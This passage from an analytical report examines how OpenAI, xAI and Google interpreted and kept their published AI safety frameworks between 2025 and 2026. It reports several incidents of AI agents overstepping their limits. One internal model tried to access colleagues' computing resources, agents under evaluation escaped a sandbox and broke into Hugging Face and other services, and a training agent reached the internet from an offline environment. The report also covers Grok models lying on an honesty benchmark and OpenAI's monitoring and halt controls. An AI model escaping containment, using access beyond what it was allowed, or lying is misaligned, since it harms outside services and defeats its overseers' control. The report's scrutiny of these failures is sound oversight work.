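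These conditions are tighter than those in Anthropic's 2024 clause, which applied even if a competitor was only about to cross a threshold. But they become easier to meet as the competitor becomes more reckless. If Alder released a dangerous model with no safeguards, Larch could say that the danger already existed, and almost any safeguards Larch used would be stronger than Alder's. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions.

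OpenAI can also decide whether and when to publish its results. In February 2025 it released deep research, an agent that compiles reports from the web, about three weeks before publishing the system card. That April it released GPT-4.1 with no system card, and told TechCrunch that none was needed because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". This explanation is plausible, since GPT-4.1 was weaker than OpenAI's best reasoning models, but OpenAI decides which of its models count as frontier models.

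### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed requirement

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests. In one of them, a set of attacks on simulated networks, it completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

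OpenAI did not think that passing all three tests proved the model deserved a High rating. The model had also solved none of the harder multi-stage attacks set by Irregular, an outside security company. OpenAI applied the High rating anyway because it could not rule out that level of ability. This was the cautious choice, and companies now often face the same decision. Transformer's *Going in blind* quotes Chris Painter of METR, who fears that "the water might boil before we can get the thermometer in".

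A High rating in cybersecurity requires safeguards against misuse by customers, which OpenAI had spent months preparing. It also requires safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI's own staff use the model on a large scale, because a model that is good at hacking might get around the company's controls from inside. The dispute is about whether that second requirement applied to GPT-5.3-Codex. The relevant words are in two columns of the same table:

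- **Safeguards:** "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", followed by a reference to an appendix and the words "for large-scale internal deployment".
- **Risk:** "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models that could bypass OpenAI's controls "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks".

Long-range autonomy means the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, sufficient to cause severe harm.

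OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact. It acknowledged in the system card that this would not be adequate for the safeguards report that the framework requires. It added, "We recently realized that the existing wording in our Preparedness Framework is ambiguous". OpenAI explained that it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model had both High cybersecurity ability and long-range autonomy, and promised to clarify this in future versions.

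The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53, a California law that has required large AI companies to follow their published frameworks since January 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a spokesperson replied that the company was confident it had complied. The spokesperson said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests, and that the company's experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

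The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker model already had the world's top scores on benchmarks of independent work. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the wording ambiguous. According to Gallagher, neither did Zvi Mowshowitz or Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. Gallagher also cites Adler's view that AI companies should not evaluate themselves. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

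### Which reading is better

OpenAI's reading, that misalignment safeguards are required only for autonomous models, makes some sense because the only reason the table gives for them is a danger that depends on autonomy. But the requirement itself isn't limited to autonomous models, and two other passages in the framework support the critics.

In the appendix that the requirement refers to, OpenAI lists several ways to show that its protection against misalignment is good enough. One is to show through testing that the model cannot act autonomously. This option would be almost pointless if a model without autonomy needed no such protection.

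The other is a separate entry for long-range autonomy, which calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in *any* tracked category. If the cybersecurity requirement also applied only to autonomous models, it would add little to this entry. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, had already identified cybersecurity as the only category that triggers these safeguards.

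The critics' reading is therefore better, but under it OpenAI could still have complied by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy. But OpenAI admitted in the system card that it did not have "robust evaluations" for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. It had listed the subject for further research ten months earlier.

The evidence OpenAI did have was mixed. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found it better at sabotage than earlier models and warned that this might weaken arguments that a model is safe because it is incapable of doing harm. But OpenAI may well have been right about the model, since Apollo found little covert misbehaviour, and the model's failure on Irregular's multi-stage attacks suggests that it could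 not have run a serious campaign alone.

OpenAI's standard of proof was uneven, though. When the tests were inconclusive, OpenAI assumed that the model was High in cybersecurity but that it was not autonomous. It had the misuse safeguards that the first assumption required, but not the misalignment safeguards it would have needed if it had assumed the model was autonomous. An uneven standard is one sign of self-deception, but people at OpenAI could also have applied it knowingly to protect a launch date. Messages from the weeks before the release might show which it was.

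OpenAI's narrow reading of its promise was weak, and the company had time to settle the question earlier. In its November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI predicted that its models would reach High in cybersecurity "in the near future". By 10 December it was planning as though each new model might reach that level, according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*. Anthropic had at least changed its security standard in writing before it released Claude Opus 4, whereas OpenAI explained what its requirement meant on launch day, in the system card for the model in question.

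In May OpenAI published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how it complies with laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) explained that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic had divided its policies in a similar way. The new document also covers some internal uses of models, where the danger is that a model gets around oversight.

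### The July incidents and the Critical threshold

On 20 July OpenAI disclosed that it had paused access to an internal model designed for long tasks, after the model misbehaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI replayed some of the situations with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. It judged everything they missed to be of low severity, including an attempt by the model to log in to other employees' computing resources without a good reason. Five months earlier OpenAI had argued that its framework did not yet require protection against a misaligned model in internal use.

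The same month, OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Critics asked whether the models involved had already reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that it looked "awfully like" they had, and asked whether OpenAI would put Critical safeguards in place before going further. Johnston thought a plain reading of the framework supported this, and pointed out that the system had operated independently for days. Whether they are right depends on how well defended the targets were and how new the attack was, and the framework does not define either.

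OpenAI soon had the same question about another model. Its own documents show how quickly its cybersecurity ratings rose:

| Model | Rating in cybersecurity | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | Below High | Very capable, but short of the threshold |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High | Not consistent enough |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Treated as High | Could not rule it out |
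| Astra, then unreleased (August 2026) | Possibly Critical | Preliminary evidence |

GPT-5.3-Codex was also treated as High in biology and chemistry, while OpenAI ruled out High for self-improvement.

### The August pause

OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, and announced this eleven days later in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also said it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

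Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and must use extreme caution with any model it *forecasts* will reach Critical. OpenAI had not established that Astra was Critical, but in February it had treated "cannot rule out" as enough for a High classification. Applying the same standard to Astra would have meant halting its development.

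OpenAI's response was close to a halt in some respects. It required its strictest security for work on Astra, and a significant number of training and testing jobs remained paused until they could meet the new requirements. Jobs that already met them went ahead. OpenAI could argue that it had now specified the safeguards and was allowing only the work that complied. But it did not describe the new controls as its Critical standard, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had met the condition for resuming work or settled for less.

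OpenAI also missed its own target for updating the framework. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to do so before any model reached Critical, but in August it was still planning the update. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI said most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. That description understates the substantial revision of April 2025, when OpenAI set the current cybersecurity thresholds.

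OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. Previously it had concentrated on staff use of frontier models and on the largest training runs. It estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. It also reported "great cost and delays" from the security work.

Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Altman, by contrast, had acknowledged that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", but Axios pointed out that neither company was stopping.

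### A second pause, and new rules

The August measures did not prevent another incident. On 20 September OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, after an agent in training got onto the internet from a supposedly offline environment and reached another company's chatbot. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

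After the July break-in, OpenAI reduced its training systems' connections to the outside world but kept some for routine purposes such as logging. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that OpenAI then had its own agents look for weaknesses, and they found flaws in almost every one of the remaining services. OpenAI then decided to train frontier models with no live internet access. It has not said what improvements would lead it to restore that access.

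OpenAI described its new system on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

A safety case changes what happens when a test is missing. Under a threshold, Larch needs stronger safeguards only if its tests suggest that the model is dangerous. With a safety case, Larch has to show why the model is safe enough for the next stage, so the lack of a good test counts against going ahead. If OpenAI had needed a safety case for its staff to use GPT-5.3-Codex, it would have had to solve the problem of the missing autonomy test first.

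The new rules also include a halt procedure that lets a central system stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. People would take much longer to give the order. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to stop the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If those times still apply, a dangerous job could run for about an hour after the system first detects a concern.

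OpenAI reported that the new standards had already led it to hold back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. But it still judges its own safety cases. It writes that the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee "may" be involved in these decisions. This is looser than the 2025 framework, under which the advisory group reviews every covered release.

### What set off the pauses

Altman presented the August pause as OpenAI keeping its commitment to step in when its models' abilities outpaced its safety work, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. His account has some support, because OpenAI tested Astra against a threshold it had written in 2025, found that the model might have crossed it, and imposed burdensome restrictions on its own work as a result.

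The order of events suggests that the July break-in mattered more. OpenAI stopped much of its models' work in research systems immediately after the break-in, before reaching any conclusion about Astra. OpenAI has not given the dates of the two-week training pause, so outsiders cannot tell whether it also began before 7 August. The September pause followed another escape and had nothing to do with a threshold. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* recounts that OpenAI's head of research, Mia Glaese, told reporters in August that everything the company was doing was "intended to prevent something like Hugging Face from happening again". OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

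OpenAI had foreseen the danger. Its 2025 framework specifically mentions models that could bypass "sandboxing", the practice of confining a model to an isolated environment, and California, which sued the company in November over the break-in, alleges that it was foreseeable. But OpenAI seems to have missed where this would happen. It had required misalignment safeguards for large-scale use by staff, but the July agents were being evaluated. The framework even calls for tests on versions of a model that rarely refuse dangerous requests, so that OpenAI can see the model's full ability. According to Business Standard, the July models were running without their usual guardrails because OpenAI expected the isolated environment to contain them.

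OpenAI tightened its rules after each incident, whereas NASA's engineers had widened what they would accept after each damaged seal. OpenAI also paused some of its training while competitors carried on and no law required it to, which the payoff table in the earlier example does not predict. But one pause lasted two weeks and the other eleven days, and another break-in could have harmed OpenAI far more than the lost time, so a company that cared only about profit might have done the same.

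The February High rating is a better test of the framework, because no public incident was pressuring OpenAI to act. OpenAI applied the misuse safeguards, which it had ready, but decided that the framework did not require the misalignment safeguards, which it did not have ready. The stricter reading would have required it to prove that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy or to put stronger controls on the model's use inside the company. Those controls might not have prevented the July break-in, since they would not necessarily have covered agents under evaluation. OpenAI did not require monitoring for all evaluations of its more capable models with tools until after the break-in.

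## Missed deadlines and narrow readings at xAI and Google

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute depended on how to read a table in OpenAI's framework. xAI set a numerical limit on how often a model may lie, which left less room for argument.

### xAI's deadlines

xAI produced only a draft for its Seoul deadline of February 2025. The draft was dated 10 February and was mostly placeholders. xAI (2025) expected it to apply only to "future models not currently in development", which excluded the Grok models already in use.

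xAI planned to publish an updated version within three months, which would have been by 10 May. It published one on 20 August, six months after the Seoul deadline. In the meantime it released Grok 4 without a safety report, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported on 17 July. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has the same date as the August framework.

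### What the honesty test measures

The August framework set two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and have "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" (xAI, 2025).

MASK uses 1,000 questions to test whether a model under pressure to lie will say something it doesn't believe. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes the method. Suppose a tester tells a model to promote a food supplement, and a customer asks whether the supplement cures diabetes. In a separate conversation, without the pressure, the tester asks what the model believes. If the model tells the customer yes but consistently answers no without the pressure, it has lied. If it answers yes both times, it is mistaken but honest. If its answers vary without the pressure, it has no settled belief, and its answer to the customer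 doesn't count as a lie.

The commentary *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. That is a fair criticism of using MASK as the only numerical limit on loss of control, since a model could answer its questions honestly and still be dangerous. The limit was also lenient, because xAI's main model, Grok 4, already met it when xAI announced it, despite lying on 43% of the questions.

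### A coding model at 71.9%

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI may have broken its rule even sooner than that date suggests. In its launch announcement, xAI disclosed that it had "quietly released" the model the week before under the codename sonic, which was probably the week in which it published the limit.

According to Gallagher, xAI considered the threshold inapplicable to a coding model. The card doesn't mention the threshold. In it, xAI says the result does "not currently pose serious concerns" because it doesn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. xAI also suggests that the result occurred because its safety training teaches the model to answer any request that doesn't clearly show a prohibited intent.

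This explanation conflicts with another part of the card. xAI says it ran all but three of the tests it ran on Grok 4 because people *can* use the model for general chat. If general use was likely enough to justify the test, it is hard to see why xAI could disregard the result.

xAI had a better argument available. It ran MASK without the software that lets the model work on code, so the score says little about whether the model lies to programmers. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater when a model acts as an agent, but that is a reason to test agents for the lies they might tell. xAI later reported such a test, which checks whether a coding agent claims to have done work it never did. In 2025 it could have proposed a test like this as a replacement for MASK before releasing the model.

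The framework's last section also leaves some room for an exception, where the expected benefits of a particular "type of release" might outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. But its example is a model with hacking skills that goes only to trusted parties, whereas xAI offered Grok Code Fast 1 through outside partners and its business service. xAI also did not claim in the card that it had weighed the benefits against the risks. The release therefore looks more like a broken promise than a narrow reading. xAI deserves credit for publishing the score, because nobody outside the company would have known otherwise.

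The coding exemption also doesn't explain what xAI did next with Grok 4 Fast, a general-purpose model. Microsoft's catalogue entry *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* gives the model a dishonesty rate of 47% when it reasons before answering and 63%, again over the limit, when it doesn't.

### What 49% can show

In November 2025 xAI reported that Grok 4.1 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, lied on 49% of the questions, and that the version that answers directly lied on 46%. Both rates were under the limit, so xAI complied with its rule. (Gallagher calls the 49% an honesty rate, but in xAI's card it is the dishonesty rate.)

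Even with this result, Grok 4.1 Thinking might lie half the time or more on other questions of this kind. With 1,000 questions, chance can easily move a score by three percentage points either way, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 52%. A model that lied exactly half the time would score 49% or lower in more than a quarter of such tests. But the 71.9% score is much too high for chance to explain.

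When a model scores this close to the limit, the company also has an incentive to test again if the first result is slightly too high. There is no evidence that xAI did this, but it didn't report how many times it ran the test. A framework could address both problems by fixing the number of runs in advance and requiring a margin, as Larch did with its quiz.

The scores are better evidence of a trend. The rise from 43% for Grok 4 to 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking is probably too large to be chance. The newer model was also more sycophantic, and gave in to a user's misleading suggestion in 19% of cases, compared with 7% for Grok 4. A rule that only requires models to score under 50% allows this kind of worsening until a model reaches the limit.

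### How the limit disappeared

The table shows the scores that xAI reported, except those for Grok 4 Fast, which come from Microsoft.

| Model | Date | Dishonesty rate | Version of MASK | Limit at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | Original | 50% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | Original | 50% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | By November 2025 | 47% | Not specified | 50% |
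| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | By November 2025 | 63% | Not specified | 50% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 49% | Original | 50% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 2026 | 27% | Modified | 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67% | Regraded | None |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90% | Regraded | None |

At the end of December 2025, xAI (2025) revised its framework to comply with California's SB 53. The revision kept the MASK limit, which therefore had some legal force from January.

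In April xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported 27% on a "modified version" of MASK, without explaining the modification. xAI gave no score for the mode in which several copies of Grok work together, because the test interferes with the instructions each copy needs. This technical reason is plausible, but xAI still released the mode without the score its rule called for.

The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June has no MASK limit or other numerical threshold for release. xAI now decides whether the risk is acceptable by "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". In 2025, it said it planned to add more thresholds.

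The new framework doesn't say why xAI dropped the limit. Judging by the published scores, xAI didn't do it to release a model that exceeded the limit, because its latest model scored well below it. The new text takes much of its terminology from the European Union's code of practice for AI, so xAI may have rewritten the document to fit European requirements. It may also have wanted to remove a number that a Californian court could hold it to.

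xAI, which now also trades as SpaceXAI, released its next model in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July and quoted Musk calling it "maximally truth-seeking". SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated six days later. It gives a dishonesty rate of 0.67% on "MASK-Rectified", which no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The company treats the result as a release indicator, not something a model can fail.

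The new grading is arguably reasonable when the audience knows the model is acting, since an actor's lines aren't lies. But the supplement customer in the earlier example would be deceived whether or not the model treated its answer as a performance. xAI published no score for Grok 4.5 under the old grading, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall from 27% came from a more honest model and how much from more lenient grading.

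SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) also reports that the model is below the June framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry. Readers can't check this, because the framework gives no numbers for them.

Removing the numbers may have changed less in practice than it appears to. The Future of Life Institute dropped xAI from fourth place to seventh in its July index, using evidence from before the June revision. It found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a release decision, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding" even while they had numbers.

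### Lawsuits against xAI

Several states are suing xAI's parent company over conduct unrelated to either numerical limit. *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok* (O'Shei, 2026) describes suits by Virginia and Oregon over sexualised images that Grok made of people without their consent. Virginia cites an estimate that Grok produced three million sexualised images in ten days around New Year 2026, including about 23,000 of children. The states allege that the company knowingly failed to block such material while advertising robust protections. According to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026), New Mexico has since sued Musk as well, alleging that the company ignored warnings from staff.

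HuffPost Greece's *Η xAI εκπαίδευσε το Grok του Μασκ με υλικό σεξουαλικής βίας* summarises a Washington Post investigation which found that xAI had loosened its filters on sexual content despite internal warnings, when its safety team had only a few members. xAI announced stronger safeguards after the outcry.

In another suit, former xAI engineer Devin Kim alleges that the company fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns. According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, Kim claims that co-founder Jimmy Ba misrepresented metrics during the rollout of the coding model "Grok Code 1" to avoid an audit required by European rules, and indicated that he would rather release an unsafe model than a poor one. Kim also claims that Ba defied Musk's instructions to set up safety processes, and that Musk eventually had to intervene. Neither xAI nor SpaceX had commented when the article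 appeared.

These are one side's allegations. If documents in the case support them, they would suggest that one executive was deliberately deceptive and that the leadership disagreed about safety. It would then make little sense to ask what xAI as a company sincerely believed.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing model card

The disputes over Google are about what it tested and what it told the public. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported that this appeared to breach three commitments: its White House pledge to publish reports on models that advanced the frontier, its Seoul promises about openness and outside assessment, and its agreement under an October 2023 G7 code of conduct to report publicly on its advanced systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses.

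Google advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model yet and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so it could hardly argue that the model was too weak for the White House pledge to apply.

On 2 April Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later it still hadn't published the report. It didn't answer when asked whether it had given the model to the British or American government's AI safety institute, although it had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute.

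Google's best defence is that the White House wording quoted by Nolan and Kahn contains no deadline, so a late report could still satisfy it. But people need a safety report most when they are deciding whether and how to use a new model, and a company with no deadline can wait until people have stopped asking for the report. The charge about outside testers is weaker, because under the Seoul text companies should explain how outsiders are involved "if at all", and failing to answer a journalist's question isn't the same as refusing ever to explain.

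The delay doesn't show that Google skipped any tests. Google said it had finished them before the launch. If so, it only had to write up and approve the results, and it chose not to postpone the launch for that.

### The Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer reasoning about hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher, whose organisation questioned Google about the release, describes what happened next.

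In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any for the new Deep Think. A spokesperson first answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the Midas Project followed up, the spokesperson added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" confirming that the model was safe to launch.

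A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had already been running on this model, so the public had spent that week using an unannounced frontier model while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

Google's first answer is inadequate even if it was true, because the rule depends on how much better an update performs, not on whether the underlying model is new. A score that rises by more than 50 points is a strong reason to test again. Google could reply that the two scores aren't directly comparable, because Deep Think gets more time to reason and Gallagher compares it with Gemini 3 Pro, not with the previous Deep Think. Skill at abstract puzzles is also not dangerous in itself, but the rule is about performance, not danger.

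The second answer is better for Google, because if it did run additional evaluations, it may have kept its promise to re-evaluate, even though it didn't publish them in time for anyone to check. But it is unclear why the spokesperson first relied on the old evaluations. The spokesperson may not have known about the new ones, or Google may have thought the old ones were enough and run more as a precaution.

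### Two ways around a rule

xAI and Google both avoided the consequences of a rule without changing its text first. xAI treated a coding model as outside the purpose of its honesty limit. Google treated a much more capable system as the same model it had already tested. In both cases the company explained its interpretation only after the release, and no outside body had the authority to reject it.

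xAI's departure was the clearer of the two, since anyone can see that 71.9 is more than 50. To show that Google broke its rule, a critic would need to know which model was running in Deep Think, what Google had tested and when, and how large an increase Google considers "material". Only Google has that information. The Future of Life Institute adds that it is unclear who inside Google, other than its executives, could stop a release.

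xAI dropped its clearer, numerical limit ten months after the coding model exceeded it, while outsiders have never been able to prove a breach of Google's vaguer wording. A company that wants to avoid embarrassment therefore has a reason to make its promises vague, as Google did. Under xAI's current framework, critics of a new Grok model would have the same difficulty proving a breach as critics of Deep Think.

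## OpenAI's alignment team, its promised computing power and the staff who left

Outsiders could check xAI's honesty limit because xAI named the test and published the scores. OpenAI's best-known promise about safety resources, made in July 2023, also included a number, a percentage, but OpenAI didn't say what the total was.

### The pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI wrote that such AI could lead to human extinction and admitted that it had no way to control it. Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. They aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years.

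OpenAI makes the promise twice in the announcement, in different words. In the summary at the top, it introduces the team and says it is "dedicating 20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date to this effort". In the body, it promises "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for the whole problem of keeping superintelligent AI under control, and says it expects many teams to contribute.

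The summary suggests that the new team was getting the compute. Under the second version, OpenAI could count work by any team on the same problem. Neither version gives the total or specifies whether "secured" includes chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. The words "to date" seem to fix the total at its July 2023 level, so the pledge would become a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company grew. Some readers still took the pledge to mean a fifth of all the compute OpenAI would have over the four years.

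The team itself didn't know how to read the promise. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. Suppose that the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. The team could then have expected any of these amounts:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
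|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% a year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

If the team received 1 unit of computing power in its first year, OpenAI was either 19 units behind or on schedule, depending on when the promised 20 units were due. Outsiders could have checked the promise only if OpenAI had published the total, a yearly schedule and a list of the work that counted toward it.

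### Refused requests

Kahn's half-dozen sources all said that the team never received close to 20%. It got its compute from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reset every quarter. When the team asked for more between budgets, executives routinely refused. According to the sources, vice president of research Bob McGrew delivered the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. OODA Loop summarises a separate report in which a team member said that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised amount. In 2026 a New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

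The team published research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but Kahn's source said the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike, who had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Sutskever made no such complaint, and said in his farewell message that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI.

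Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They described an approach that relied more on testing models under development than on theories about controlling future ones. This may have been an honest change of research strategy, but they didn't say what had happened to the promised 20% of computing power.

OpenAI didn't keep its promise, at least as far as the team was concerned. It couldn't plausibly claim that it lacked the compute, because the pledge covered only what it already had or had arranged to get. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI ever intended to keep the promise. Five of Kahn's sources said that the problems got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, in which Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman. The team then had nobody with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said that the shortage had existed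 from the start. If the five are right, OpenAI may have made the pledge sincerely and stopped caring about it when the team's sponsor lost power, but if the other source is right, it may have promised compute it never set aside. OpenAI's internal budgets from the autumn of 2023 would help settle this.

Mother Jones' *Sam Altman is having a really weird week* (2026) repeats two differing accounts of Altman's sincerity from the New Yorker investigation, both from people who served on OpenAI's board. Sue Yoon, a former member, said that he was no "Machiavellian villain" but could convince himself of his own changing sales pitches, which is close to self-deception. The other, who is unnamed, described an almost sociopathic lack of concern about the consequences of deceiving people. Both described his character in general, so neither account shows what he believed about the compute pledge.

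### Later claims about resources

In September 2026 OpenAI said that it had moved 5 to 10% of its computing power to safety. This could be far more computing power than it pledged in 2023, even though the percentage is lower, because it is a share of a much larger total. If OpenAI's capacity had grown tenfold since July 2023, from 100 units a year to 1,000, 5% would be 50 units a year. At that rate OpenAI would provide the 20 units in the lower two rows of the table in about five months. The four years end in July 2027, so on the most generous reading OpenAI could still keep its promise.

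That reading requires the work to be of the right kind, though. OpenAI's 2023 announcement separated research on superintelligence from its existing work on making products such as ChatGPT safe. "Safety" in 2026 could also include monitoring agents and securing training systems. These tasks are urgent, but a company would need to do much of them just to keep operating, and they may not help control AI that is smarter than people.

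OpenAI's August figure of about 20% extra computing power for monitoring is easier to interpret because it covers a particular activity, and an assessor inside the company could measure it. In October, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that they invest "significant resources" in keeping models' reasoning readable, a claim too vague for anyone to check.

OpenAI has also closed other teams with related missions. It disbanded its AGI readiness team in October 2024, when its senior adviser for AGI readiness, Miles Brundage, resigned, according to The Obsolete Newsletter. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) *OpenAI 2024-2025* (digidai, 2026) reports that the company disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after sixteen months, and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Closing a team makes its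 resources harder to trace, because there is no longer a team budget to compare with a promise. The work may still continue, since OpenAI can move the staff to other groups.

### What leavers had to sign

In the week that the Superalignment team ended, the news site Vox revealed one reason why former OpenAI staff had said so little in public. According to Kahn, departing employees received a separation agreement that barred them from criticising OpenAI or even acknowledging that the ban existed. If they broke it, the company could take back their vested equity, the stake in OpenAI that they had already earned. OpenAI told them they would also lose the equity if they refused to sign.

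Altman wrote that he hadn't known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that it was already correcting its paperwork, and that former employees worried about their agreements could come to him to have them changed. Later that month OpenAI dropped the ban on criticism from its standard agreement and released most former staff from the ban.

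Vox then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. Altman may have signed them without reading every clause, so his signature doesn't prove that he knew about this power, but the power was written into the founding papers of OpenAI's equity scheme. The withdrawal may also have been incomplete. According to the essayist gwern, a harsh critic of the company, OpenAI could still stop former employees from selling their equity as of July 2025.

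OpenAI never enforced the clause, but the threat still deterred people from speaking openly. Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared for their jobs, their equity or both. The secrecy also misled outsiders, who before May 2024 could reasonably have concluded that senior researchers who left OpenAI quietly had no complaints.

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024) and asked for better protection for whistleblowers. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness but offered few details. Confidentiality agreements may explain the lack of detail,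 but readers still had little evidence for judging the accusation.

Altman has offered another explanation for the departures. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, he told the New Yorker that his "vibes" don't fit with much of traditional AI safety, and defended his changes of position by saying that the field changes quickly.

### Two resignations in 2026

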